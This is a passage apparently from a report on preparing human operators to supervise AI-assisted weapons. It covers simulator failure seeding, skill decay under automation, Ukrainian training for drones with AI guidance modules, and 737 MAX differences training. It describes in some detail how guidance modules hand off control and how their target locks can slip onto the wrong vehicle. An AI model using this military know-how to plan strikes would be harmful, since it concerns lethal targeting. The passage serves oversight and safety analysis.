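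Instructors therefore have to use seeded failures, system errors that they deliberately place in an exercise. If they seed the failure in five of each trainee's 50 runs, nearly all trainees get some practice with it, but they encounter it 50 times as often as operators would in the field.

Making failures more frequent in training than in the field can distort an operator's later decisions. Suppose the box on the screen flickers in nine out of ten failures, but also in one normal run in twenty. In 100 training runs with ten seeded failures, the trainee sees a flicker in nine failed runs and four or five normal ones. A flicker means about a 67 per cent chance of failure, and overruling the model is usually right. Now suppose that 10,000 field runs include only 20 failures. The operator sees a flicker in 18 failed runs and 499 normal ones, so the chance of failure after a flicker is only 3.5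 per cent. A flicker may still justify a second look, but an operator who rejects the model's output every time will nearly always be wrong.

### An exercise that exaggerated a hazard

Airline training offers a serious example. On 12 November 2001, an American Airlines Airbus A300 flew into the wake of a Boeing 747 over New York. The first officer pushed the rudder back and forth until the tail fin broke off, and 265 people died, according to AVweb.

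The airline's course had taught that the rudder could help control a roll. In one of its simulator exercises, described in Plane & Pilot's *Pedal To The Metal*, instructors told pilots they were taking off behind a heavy 747. In the FAA's *AA587 findings* (2022), the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the exercise could have given the first officer "an unrealistic and exaggerated view of the effects of wake turbulence" and taught him control movements that would produce a very different response in flight.

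The Board said only that the exercise "could have" had these effects. It also found that the first officer tended to overreact to wake turbulence, and that the design of the A300's rudder system contributed. It still recommended guidance for airlines on avoiding such "negative training", according to an NTSB press release. Software faults can also cause simulators to mislead pilots, as later happened with some Boeing 737 MAX simulators.

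### Seeding failures without exaggerating them

One remedy is to make the conditions in which the model fails more common in training, instead of adding failures directly. Suppose smoke is present in one run in 100 and the model fails in one smoky run in five, which gives the same overall rate of one failure in 500 runs. If the instructor gives each trainee 15 smoky runs and lets the model fail at its true rate in smoke, 96 per cent of trainees will see at least one failure. They will also learn, correctly, that the model fails in about a fifth of smoky runs. They need to know that smoke is rarer in the field than in the course, but they can see smoke for themselves, so they can allow for this more easily than for an inflated failure rate.

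Trainees can rehearse a failure in a simulator only when testers know which conditions cause it. It makes sense to separate drills from missions. In a drill, the instructor announces that half the cases contain an error, and the trainee practises spotting the errors. In a mission, the trainee works for hours with a model that is nearly always right, and an unannounced failure may or may not occur. Telling trainees the real failure rate should also help.

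The missions also need variety, or crews will start to recognise them, as Patriot crews did. If a launcher always goes missing behind the same barn, for example, crews will learn to expect it there.

Instructors can use test results and incident reports to find failures to include in training scenarios. Simulation can reveal more, because developers can change one factor at a time, such as fog or camouflage, and see when detection fails. Hofmeijer and colleagues note that researchers use synthetic images much less to probe models in this way than to train them. Developers should confirm each simulated failure with real images where they can, or crews may practise for a failure caused only by the simulator's graphics. They also need to repeat the work for each new version of the system, or crews may train on failures from an older one.

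### From simulation to flight

The US X-62A is a modified F-16 that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has used to test machine-learning pilots. In its early AI flights, it used simulated weapons against simulated opponents, while a safety pilot on board stood ready to take over. DARPA (2023) reports no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which its programme manager said were to be expected.

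The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, ending with a dogfight against a crewed F-16 (DefenseScoop, 2024). The U.S. Air Force reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights. Not all of these changes can have corrected simulator errors, but a trainer built around the first flight's software would have been badly out of date by the last. The programme tested the software and how far pilots trusted it, but not whether simulator practice helps people supervise it.

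The Air Force is preparing operators for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. The software is a separate product from the airframe. Collins Aerospace's Sidekick flies the General Atomics version and Shield AI's Hivemind flies Anduril's, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*. Task & Purpose reported that a unit at Nellis Air Force Base, Nevada, planned to start with simulations and then base flight tests on them.

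In April 2026, members of that unit controlled Anduril's YFQ-44A on live flights from Edwards Air Force Base in California. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA* emphasises that these were operators and not just engineers or test pilots. Another exercise followed at Creech Air Force Base, Nevada. This order of training seems sensible, because people who have practised on a simulator can find its errors while the aircraft is still experimental. The Air Force doesn't appear to have published how the software's mistakes in flight compared with those in simulation, or how well the operators caught them.

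### Whether simulator practice carries over

The best test of a simulator is a transfer experiment, which compares people who trained on it with people who didn't, measuring both groups on the real equipment. The Army Research Institute reviewed helicopter simulators and found that such experiments with real aircraft were rare. It also found no scientific support for the common belief that a simulator has to replicate the aircraft to train pilots well.

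A fairly simple simulator can replace some of the flying hours in basic flight training. Stewart, Dohme and Nullmeyer replaced 7.8 hours in the aircraft with nine hours in a relatively low-fidelity simulator for a group of beginners. The students reached the required standard without falling behind or leaving the course, and the simulator hours presumably cost less.

A beginner can learn to hover a drone in a simulator with crude graphics, but recognising a model's errors is a different skill. To learn which lorries a model mistakes for launchers, a trainee has to see those lorries in the simulator and see the model make the same mistakes it would make in the field.

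Evidence on that skill is thinner. The Berlin students took their final test in the same simulator they had trained on, so their results don't show whether the skill transfers to real equipment. Patriot crews kept making mistakes in unscripted tests, which is a reason not to assume that it does.

A live transfer experiment would also run into the exposure problem. If 40 crews each did ten runs with a model that fails once in 500 runs, the researchers could expect fewer than one failure. They would have to provoke failures on the range with smoke, decoys or camouflage that they already know will fool the model.

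## Do supervisors keep the skill to take over?

An operator who rightly rejects a model's output still has to do the job without it. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist writing mainly about industrial plants, argued that this gets harder as the automation improves.

Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave people the rest, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Something has probably gone wrong by the time operators take over, so they need more skill than usual. But the machine has been doing the ordinary work that used to give them practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

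She also noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. Something similar could happen with drones. Pilots who first learned to search and steer for themselves can fall back on that experience, but recruits who start with a model that marks vehicles for them may have little of it.

### Control, judgement and override

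Taking over a weapon involves physical control, such as steering a drone or keeping a camera on a moving vehicle. Bainbridge thought fine timing suffers most from lack of practice. An out-of-practice plant operator may overcorrect, making the process swing around its target, and then can't tell whether a fault or their own clumsiness is causing the swings.

Taking over also involves judging the situation. People recall knowledge easily only if they use it often, and they need an up-to-date picture of what is happening. Bainbridge describes manual operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who hasn't been following events lacks that picture and can't get it from earlier practice.

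To override the machine, a supervisor must notice that it is wrong, decide to step in, and use the right controls in the right order. Studies of skill decay (the loss of a trained skill through lack of use) rarely measure these as a single skill, so the evidence comes from studies of the separate parts.

### How fast unused skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combines 189 results from 53 articles. The abstract gives an average loss of 1.4 standard deviations of the trained group's scores after gaps in practice of more than a year, though the results table seems to give about 1.3, from only three results. If scores follow a normal curve, a loss of 1.3 would leave the average person ahead of only about one in ten newly trained people.

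Across breaks of all lengths, performance fell by 1.15 standard deviations on mental tasks and 0.75 on physical tasks. It fell by 1.00 on tasks scored for accuracy, but by only 0.32 on tasks scored for speed. A crew returning from a long break might therefore still be quick but make more mistakes, which a drill that measures only speed could miss.

A commander can't use these averages to predict how long a skill will last. The loss was larger after one to seven days (1.01) than after one to three months (0.65), presumably because the experiments used different tasks. About 88 per cent of the results came from laboratories. Arthur and colleagues also didn't focus on perceptual skills such as telling similar objects apart, which is much of what an operator does when identifying targets.

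*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) covers 457 reports on procedures with a physical component. Without use, people lost half of their accuracy gains from training after about 6.5 months and half of their speed gains after about 13 months.

Studies disagree about whether people retain fixed sequences, such as the steps for switching a weapon to manual, better than open-ended tasks. Arthur and colleagues found in a meta-analysis that they do, but suspected that an uneven mix of experiments had produced the result. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another meta-analysis, found the opposite. A unit would have to test its own crews to find out.

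### Pilots who could fly but lost their place

Airline pilots show what happens when people keep working but a machine does part of the job. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year, in a full simulator. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation, then had the pilots navigate with older radio equipment and deal with instruments that failed without an alert.

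| What the pilot had to do | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| Hold the assigned course by hand on arrival | 1 of 48 assignments |
| Hold the assigned speed by hand on arrival | 7 of 48 assignments |
| Hold the assigned altitude by hand on arrival | 5 of 48 assignments |
| Find the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 pilots |
| Fly the correct heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 pilots |
| Keep to the assigned altitude with a faulty altimeter | 12 of 16 pilots |
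| Avoid a stall warning with false airspeed readings | 15 of 16 pilots |

Hand-flying on arrival was not significantly worse than flying on autopilot, although only two of the pilots ever practised with all the aids off. Navigation was much worse. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without an error, and three went below the minimum safe height for the approach.

The instrument failures are the closest match to overriding a machine. Every pilot remarked that something was wrong with the altimeter, but five didn't check the other altimeters in the cockpit, which were working, and all five strayed from their altitude. When the false airspeed readings led to a stall warning, the pilots should have lowered the nose and added thrust. Fourteen lowered the nose, but only five added thrust.

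Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow what the automation is doing may keep their skills better. That is plausible, but a correlation among 16 people can't establish it.

Nobody had tested these pilots when they were younger, so the errors may include things they never did well. The test was also harder than a real flight, because most of them didn't know the airport and the co-pilot had instructions not to point out problems. Pilots sometimes had trouble flying by hand, too. During the climb after an abandoned landing, pilots steering by hand with some automation still on missed 12 of 32 speed assignments, compared with 2 of 32 when they had less automation. Switching off only part of a system may leave its operator with an awkward mixture of tasks.

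### Doctors who worked with AI on some days

Looking for growths on a colonoscopy video is similar to looking for vehicles on a drone feed, and in both cases a learned model draws boxes around what it finds. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a model in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others.

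The researchers compared only examinations done without AI. In the three months before its introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4 per cent. The drop of six percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex didn't remove it.

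The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres then took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients may have differed in ways the records don't show, and the doctors were busier.

The detection rate with AI also supports this doubt. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which is below the earlier rate without AI. AI usually raises detection in randomised trials, so a lower rate even with its help could mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues prefer another explanation, that AI's apparent benefit in such trials comes partly from doctors getting worse without it.

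Other specialists disagreed about how much weight to give the result. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), saw several reasons not to blame AI alone. Omer Ahmad of University College London thought the findings "temper the current enthusiasm" for adopting AI quickly, according to Digital Health's *AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that clinicians had lost skills this way, and listed seasonal variation as one possible explanation.

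A larger trial has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found polyps of at least five millimetres in 29.7 per cent of patients before the AI period and 30.0 per cent after it. Seven of the doctors were fairly inexperienced and may have improved anyway over the two years, which could hide a loss. But the rate for the six experienced doctors also hardly changed, going from 28.3 to 27.2 per cent.

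Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The harm may therefore be a habit of relying on the AI, which disappears once people stop using it. This wouldn't reassure an armed force much, because weapon crews have to take over when a system they use every day suddenly fails. Their situation is closer to that of the Polish doctors than the Norwegian ones.

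### What this means for weapon crews

Little public military data exists on this. Arthur and colleagues cite an experiment in which extra practice at taking apart and reassembling an M60 machine gun reduced later forgetting. No published study appears to have measured how well operators recognise targets, fly drones or run air-defence engagements by hand after months of relying on a learned model, though armed forces may hold such results privately. For now, the best available evidence comes from pilots and doctors.

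**Identifying targets by eye.** The colonoscopy studies suggest that people who regularly use a model could get worse at spotting things without it, but the evidence is mixed. The experienced doctors had each done more than 1,000 examinations without AI before these studies began. An analyst who has used Maven since the first week of training has no such experience and may never have learned to search an image without it.

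**Flying a drone without assistance** is mostly hand-eye skill, so it should last fairly well in pilots who learned it thoroughly. The exception is any part of the flying that the software always does. For example, if a model steers the last few hundred metres of every attack, pilots stop practising the part that needs the finest timing. If the model takes over because jamming has cut the radio link, pilots can't intervene, however skilled they are.

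To run an air-defence engagement manually, the crew has to track many aircraft, remember which routes friendly flights use, and notice when one source of information contradicts another. These tasks resemble the ones the 747 pilots did worst. The Patriot crews of 2003 also struggled with them, but the Army had cut their training years earlier, so it is unclear whether they had forgotten these skills or never had them.

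Commanders' skills fade too. Bainbridge noted that an operator who calls a supervisor for help gains nothing if the supervisor is equally out of practice. A tactical director who last ran a manual engagement several postings ago may be in that position.

### Keeping the skill, and what it costs

Bainbridge's simplest suggestion was that operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift. Some would probably like to, since she knew of a plant where operators switched to manual at night unless managers were present. But if a weapon is on duty, turning off a useful model means missing more targets while it is off. Analysts could instead spend half an hour a week, or 26 hours a year, searching recorded footage without the boxes the model draws, then comparing their answers with the known ones.

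These sessions would also produce the missing data. Suppose that operators normally find 80 per cent of targets unaided. A unit would need to test them on about 290 targets before it introduces the model and another 290 afterwards to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 70 per cent. A unit that pools its results can easily reach those numbers, but one person would take much longer, so the comparison is more useful for checking a training programme than for withdrawing an individual's certificate.

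In override drills, the crew practises the change of control itself by noticing a problem, saying aloud what is wrong, switching the weapon to the right mode, handling the next few targets by hand and then returning control to the system. Five ten-minute drills a month take 10 hours a year. The drills need to vary. Casner and colleagues found that pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training did no better than the rest, perhaps because the airlines had rehearsed only a few familiar failures. The drills should also use the real console or a close copy. In Arthur and colleagues' review, people lost about twice as much skill when the test conditions differed from training, although only four of the results compared came from changed conditions.

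Currency rules would set the longest permitted gap between manual sessions. If half of the gain in accuracy disappears in 6.5 months, about a quarter would be gone after three months and well over half after a year. A half-day check every three months takes 16 hours a year and seems a reasonable starting point, though the interval is partly guesswork. *Skill Acquisition and Retention in Training*, from Australia's defence research organisation, DSTO, warns that estimates of how much training a force needs depend heavily on how planners model skill loss.

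The rule also has to distinguish practice with the model from practice without it. Casner and colleagues describe aviation rules that let a pilot fly alone in good visibility after almost two years without flying, but withdraw the right to fly on instruments, which demands more thinking, after six months. Yet those rules count flights in which automation replaces most of that thinking. The 747 pilots had not maintained their manual navigation skills despite flying 623 hours in a year. A drone operator's log should therefore record hours without the model separately.

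Together, these measures would take each operator 52 hours a year, not counting instructors' time. That is about a quarter of the 220 hours the Marine Corps requires to train an attack-drone operator initially. For a unit of 60 operators, it comes to 3,120 hours a year, or nearly two people's full-time work. Busy units will be tempted to skip these measures, particularly if the model has been working well.

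### When there is no time to take over

Some attacks are too fast for manual practice to help. Suppose that 20 attack drones approach at 50 metres a second and the radar first detects them 15 kilometres away. They will arrive in five minutes, and a crew that needs 30 seconds to engage each one by hand can engage only ten in that time. A force that expects this kind of attack would do better to train operators and commanders to decide when the automatic mode should be on, in which directions and against which kinds of target. They can make these decisions minutes or hours ahead, with the schedule of friendly flights in front of them.

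Bainbridge supports part of this argument. She wrote that a process that can fail within seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment. If that isn't possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process shouldn't be built. Training therefore can't make up for a weapon that picks the wrong target and fires within seconds. Its designers have to fix it, or the commander has to keep it away from places where that mistake would matter.

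When there is slightly more time, she thought, a response that operators have practised until it is automatic could give them a few minutes to think. The obvious such response for a weapon crew is to hold fire, which takes much less skill than fighting the battle by hand. Whether holding fire is safe depends on the weapon. When a loitering munition breaks off its attack, the force usually loses only an opportunity, so the operator can learn to abort whenever there is real doubt. If an air-defence crew holds fire during a real raid, the crew and the people it is defending may be killed.

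This is why the decision to switch off automatic fire still depends on the crew's manual skill. Suppose friendly jets are due back during a quiet night. A commander who has recently watched the crew handle three tracks at once by hand, but lose control at eight, can reasonably turn off automatic fire until the jets land, and turn it back on if a large raid appears. If the crew hasn't run a manual engagement for a year, the commander doesn't know whether it could handle even one track.

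## How does Ukraine train operators of AI-assisted drones in wartime?

Ukrainian drone pilots generally learn to fly by hand before they use software that steers for them, so they start with the manual skill that supervisors of automated systems tend to lose. They also keep practising it, because drones under full human control still far outnumber those that can finish an attack by themselves (*The Dawn of the A.I. Drone*, New York Times, 2025). A new pilot takes about half a year from enlistment to fly most missions alone, but may get less than a day of training on automatic guidance in that time.

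### From recruit to pilot

Ukraine's drone operators train by several routes, and many people take a public course before they enlist. The 3rd Army Corps runs Killhouse Academy, which offers civilians and soldiers a basic course of six daytime or nine evening sessions (The Washington Times, 2026). Civilians can also sign a contract that guarantees them service as a drone operator (Kyiv Post, *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?*).

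The table follows a typical recruit. It is based on Kyiv Post's interviews from May 2026 and on interviews that Matlack and Gill conducted in Ukraine in 2025, reported in *Teaching the humans in the loop* (2026).

| Stage | Length | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Basic military training | 51 days | Includes 209 hours of unit-level operations, some of them on surviving enemy drones |
| Flight school | 39 days for a Mavic (a small Chinese quadcopter), 40–45 for a Vampir bomber, nearly two months for a first-person-view drone | Classroom lessons and flights on one type of drone |
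| Unit course | 3–4 weeks in the 1st Azov Corps | The unit's own systems |
| Junior pilot | About 3 months in the 4th Heavy Brigade | Missions in a three-person section under a veteran |

Basic training, a first-person-view course and three months as a junior pilot would take a recruit about six and a half months in total, not counting any waiting or a separate unit course. This total combines figures from different centres and units, and they change quickly. The army has lengthened basic training several times during the war.

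At the training centre that Matlack and Gill describe, the General Staff sets 70 per cent of the curriculum and the instructors choose the rest, so they can add a lesson on a new Russian jammer without waiting for approval. Instructors at another centre told Kyiv Post that they usually teach about ten students each and that few fail. These instructors send some graduates to their units with a warning that the graduates need more practice. No official pass rate or required number of simulator hours appears to be public.

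Pilots can train on at least two Ukrainian simulators. Obriy, which the armed forces sponsor, covers short flights over about two square kilometres of standard terrain. FPV Battleground, which six developers built for about $50,000, adds wind, weather and jamming, including the loss of the radio link as a drone nears a protected target. Its developers claim it reproduces flight with 90 to 95 per cent accuracy, though they acknowledge pilots disagree about the rest. It doesn't yet include Russian vehicles or soldiers that shoot back or run for cover, so trainees can't use it to practise following a target that reacts to them.

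In the last stage, new pilots shadow an experienced team at the front. The person in charge of this stage told Matlack and Gill that it was the most critical part of the training.

### Who runs and accredits the schools

The armed forces, individual brigades, volunteer organisations, private companies and drone manufacturers all run schools for drone operators. Until October 2024 the private ones were largely unregulated. The government then began a pilot project to certify schools. UNN's *Cabinet of Ministers launches pilot project to certify UAV operator schools* describes it as a two-year experiment, which would have run until about October 2026.

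To get a licence, a school needs a training programme, at least three drones and more than three certified instructors, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Government starts certification of private schools for drone operators* (2024). Babel's *In October, more than 10 private UAV schools passed certification* reports that each school writes its own programme to the Defence Ministry's requirements. Graduates who pass the exams receive a certificate entitling them to military specialty 216, for drone crew members. The published conditions don't mention machine vision.

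The number of accredited schools depends on the definition. Early in the scheme, the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *The Ministry of Defence has certified over 30 schools for drone operators* gave a total of 33. Militarnyi's *More than 5,000 UAV Operators Trained for Ukrainian Defense Forces* relays ministry figures for 2025 that list only eight schools with "certified status" and 34 institutions with permits to train specialists, 19 of them for drones. The earlier 33 schools probably held what the ministry later called permits.

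The number of operators trained is just as hard to establish. The ministry counts more than 5,000 in 2025. The manufacturer Skyfall told Kyiv Post that it had trained over 20,000 since 2023, including pilots switching to a new type of drone. Three volunteer organisations told Matlack and Gill that they had trained a combined total of more than 250,000 people since 2022, in skills ranging from flying to engineering. Some people may appear in more than one total, but the gap suggests that a lot of training happens outside the ministry's count.

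The ministry can also give a volunteer school "critical status", which exempts some of its staff from being called up. In return, the school must train a set number of service members. The exemption keeps good instructors in place, but the quota gives the school a reason to pass weak students, much as a Patriot battalion has a reason to pass its own crews. The three months of supervised flying offer some protection because the unit quickly finds out whether a graduate can fly.

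### What a guidance module asks of the pilot

A machine-vision guidance module is a small computer that connects to a drone's camera and flight controls. The cheapest cost roughly $70, according to The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*. The pilot still chooses the target with most modules, so the drone counts as a semi-autonomous weapon system under US definitions.

The New York Times watched a test of Underdog, a module from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics. The pilot flew the drone to within sight of a moving car and put a square cursor over it, while a small window showed a steady close-up. He approved the attack, the word "ENGAGE" appeared, and the module took over the steering. He took his hands off the controls and let the drone dive almost to the windscreen, then took control again and banked away. The pilot was the only check on whether the target was the right one. When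 he turned the drone towards the van he was sitting in, the software briefly offered to lock on to that as well.

Pilots need a working radio link to abort an AI-guided attack, but in combat they use AI guidance modules largely because they expect to lose that link. In an attack near the Russian border, a pilot with the call sign Lipa flew a Bumblebee, an AI-guided quadcopter from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Before Lipa handed over control, his navigator compared the picture with a digital map and agreed that they had found the right building. The drone lost contact during its descent and continued. Neither man could have stopped it after that, so they had to identify the building correctly before the handover.

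The pilot also has to choose when to hand control to the software. NORDA's early modules could steer the drone for the last 400 metres, and the summer 2025 version could steer it for the last 2,000. At 80 kilometres an hour, those distances take 18 and 90 seconds. Handing over early helps to beat jamming, but a lorry looks only a fifth as wide from 2,000 metres as from 400, so the pilot has a worse view of what they are selecting. The longer flight also gives a civilian car more time to drive into the drone's path.

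AI modules divide the work between software and pilot differently, even when they come from one company. The Fourth Law's TFL-1 steers a drone into a target over the last 500 metres, while its TFL-2 calculates when to drop a bomb and then returns control to the pilot, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor. The company's module for hunting Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities, only draws a green outline around the target, and the pilot does all the flying. A pilot who switches modules has to relearn when the software is steering.

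### How a lock goes wrong

A simple module follows a patch of pixels, which the Kyiv Independent explains can be disguised by shadows and treelines. The Fourth Law says its newer software recognises the object itself and can follow it through such places. A pilot with an older module would do better to look at the road ahead and avoid locking on to a lorry about to enter a wood.

Software that recognises objects can cause a different problem by moving the pilot's aim to the wrong one. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a pilot with the call sign Mex said his system had been trained to recognise cars and motorcycles. If he set his mark two or three kilometres away during the approach, the system would adjust to the car by itself. This helps when there is only one car. If a farmer's van is parked beside a military one, the same correction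 could presumably move the aim to the farmer's van, because the module couldn't distinguish the two, though Mex didn't describe such a case. Kate Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told The Kyiv Independent that the software can tell a vehicle from a person but not a soldier from a civilian, or a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one.

Weather and speed also affect performance. In a trial of a longer-range system, light rain blurred a drone's camera and sent the drone off course for about 20 minutes before it recovered. According to Kyiv Post, one manufacturer says its module can track moving targets from up to 150 metres away, at up to 60 kilometres an hour and in winds of up to 10 metres a second. Such definite limits are easy to teach, but nobody seems to have published how often locks fail within them.

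### How long the training takes

Soldiers can learn to use autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews up to early 2025. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* relays a claim that new operators learn to use the TFL-1 module in about ten seconds. In 2024, a Ukrainian commander known as Magyar said such modules put beginners on a level with experienced pilots, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Tests FPV Drone with Target Detection, Lock-On, and Tracking System*.

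This seems to conflict with an estimate Matlack and Gill heard repeatedly, that up to 80 per cent of a mission's success depends on the pilot. The estimate is a rule of thumb and comes partly from people who sell training. Still, both views could be right about different parts of the flight. A module replaces the pilot's hand-eye skill in the last few seconds, but the pilot still has to get the drone there through jamming, find the target and recognise it.

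Ten seconds may be enough to learn which switch to press, but it isn't enough to learn what a bad lock looks like. Public accounts of Ukrainian courses don't describe exercises in which a lock fails. The Berlin experiments suggest that trainees need to experience such failures themselves. Ukrainian pilots probably do so at the front, losing some drones in the process.

Controlling several drones takes longer to learn. The New York Times reports that Sine Engineering, another Ukrainian company, runs a multi-day course for front-line teams on software that lets one pilot launch dozens of drones and send them to wait near a target. In the final exercise, two teams gathered five drones over a field, where pilots could take manual control of them to attack.

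### Hit rates

Most of the figures for these modules come from the companies that sell them. One of them, The Fourth Law, claims two to four times as many successful strikes, but Defence Matters notes that no independent test data have appeared. RBC-Ukraine cites a Le Monde report of a trial by a front-line unit.

| Claimed result | Origin | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hits rose from 20% to 80% | The Fourth Law's founder, on one brigade | Preliminary, and from the seller |
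| Over 70% direct hits | Bumblebee sales pamphlet | From the seller |
| Success rose from 10–20% to 70–80% | CSIS, from interviews | Not a controlled test; forces expect a hit within a "reasonable radius" |
| First 10 launches all hit | Front-line unit testing TFL-1 | Very small sample |

Ten hits in a row is good evidence that a module works, but it leaves the hit rate uncertain, because a drone that hits 74 per cent of the time has a one-in-twenty chance of doing the same. None of the figures measures how often the drone hit something other than the pilot's intended target.

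Technicians who work with these weapons at the front, including a captain in the Khartia Brigade, told The New York Times that AI-guided weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. This doesn't necessarily contradict the sellers' figures. If jamming cuts the link, even a skilled pilot can't steer, so the module does much better. Without jamming, the skilled pilot may do better, so training should cover when to leave the module off.

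Interception is a newer use of AI-assisted drones. Varenikova (2026) reports dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones between November 2025 and June 2026 but not the number of attempts, so the success rate can't be calculated from these figures.

### How experience travels back from the front

Manufacturers hear about problems quickly. According to Matlack and Gill, the best manufacturers run a 24-hour telephone line and sometimes advise crews during a mission. Staff classify each problem and pass it to the design, production or training team. Manufacturers' instructors occasionally go to the front with units. One foreign company makes all its employees in Ukraine take the five-week pilots' course, so that its engineers meet the people who will use the product.

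Instructors also have to keep their skills and courses up to date. At the centre that Matlack and Gill describe, they practise with other experienced operators for two or three days a month, and Azov's commanders revise their courses every cycle. The Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch for drone warfare, promise that instructors will keep supporting graduates online.

Developers use the same contacts to update the guidance software. The New York Times reports that during Bumblebee's combat trials, its developers logged data from each mission, collected pilots' comments, and then released updates that teams could download remotely. Abto Software instead delivers its software on encrypted USB drives, according to its *AI-powered module for autonomous FPV last-mile navigation*.

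None of these accounts mentions a formal notice telling pilots what an update has changed. Pilots probably hear from the engineers on call, the manufacturer's trainers or each other. This may work well for a team that helped test the update, but a pilot in another brigade may hear only about the improvements.

### What the speed costs

Standards vary between schools. Matlack and Gill cite a study of basic training by the Ukrainian charity Come Back Alive, which found that quality depended less on the programme than on how each centre carried it out. Funding varies too. The instructors who spoke to Kyiv Post thought theirs was adequate, while dev.ua reports that private schools don't have enough money to train the military.

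Certificates go to individuals, although a strike takes a whole crew. Recruits for the Ukrainian Land Forces' "Drone Line" units practise together as a crew, platoon or company after their course, but the published outline doesn't include a crew certificate. Commanders decide when a team is ready. This is quick, and a commander who sees the crew every day may judge better than a visiting examiner. It also means that a certificate or recommendation from one brigade may not mean much in another.

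Good instructors are pilots who could otherwise be flying at the front, and the armed forces, volunteer groups and manufacturers compete for them. Combat experience doesn't make someone a good teacher. The Unmanned Systems Forces' *Training within the Developing Teaching and Leadership Competencies for USF Training Center* (February 2026) describes a four-day course to improve their instructors' teaching.

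### Russian training

Russia aims to train 1.5 million drone operators by 2030 and has thousands of training facilities, according to research cited by Matlack and Gill. The target presumably includes many people with only basic skills. Ukrainian operators guessed that their side had 25,000 to 40,000 active pilots in spring 2026.

Known course lengths look similar. Russian crews for heavy-lift drones train for about two months, and the Moscow military district has five to seven training grounds for them, according to a Russian officer's account relayed by Janes. The crews practise delivering cargo, moving under cover and laying mines.

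Russia uses automatic target lock too, and CSIS considers Russia's V2U drone the closest anyone has come to full autonomy. There is little public information on what Russian operators learn about how such systems fail.

### What depends on the war

Some Ukrainian practices would work anywhere, such as leaving part of the curriculum to instructors, bringing manufacturers into the classroom, and supervising new pilots for several months. US attack-drone courses last only a few weeks, so a supervised period afterwards would be a substantial addition.

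Some parts of Ukraine's training depend on its years of fighting. Ukrainian pilots fly often, against real jamming, and frequently see the result on another drone's video within minutes. Manufacturers get data from thousands of combat flights. A peacetime force can build jammers and moving targets, but these can only imitate tactics it already knows about. In March 2026 Ukraine announced that it would stop sending recruits to partner countries for training, partly because those countries lacked experience of modern warfare.

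Ukrainian crews can also learn from failures in combat because their drones are cheap. The Fourth Law sells one with its guidance module for about $480, and if the target lock slips onto an empty field, the crew loses little more than that. The same mistake in a crowded street could kill many people, so a force that expects to fight in towns can't leave its pilots to discover these failures in combat.

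## How are airline pilots trained when an aircraft changes, and what went wrong with the 737 MAX?

Airline pilots learn about aircraft changes through a formal system, whereas Ukrainian drone pilots seem to hear about updates informally. When a manufacturer changes an airliner, the regulator compares the new variant with the old one and sets the minimum training pilots need to switch between them. The outcome is usually unremarkable, but for the Boeing 737 MAX, US regulators accepted a course that required no simulator and did not cover software that could push the aircraft's nose down. Two MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

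### Type ratings and differences training

A type rating is a permanent endorsement on a pilot's certificate showing that the pilot has completed the training and tests for one type of aircraft. US rules require the captain of any jet to hold one. A single rating, "B-737", covers every 737 from the original model of 1967 to the MAX. Pilots who hold it don't need a new rating for each new model, but they may need differences training, which covers only the changes between two variants.

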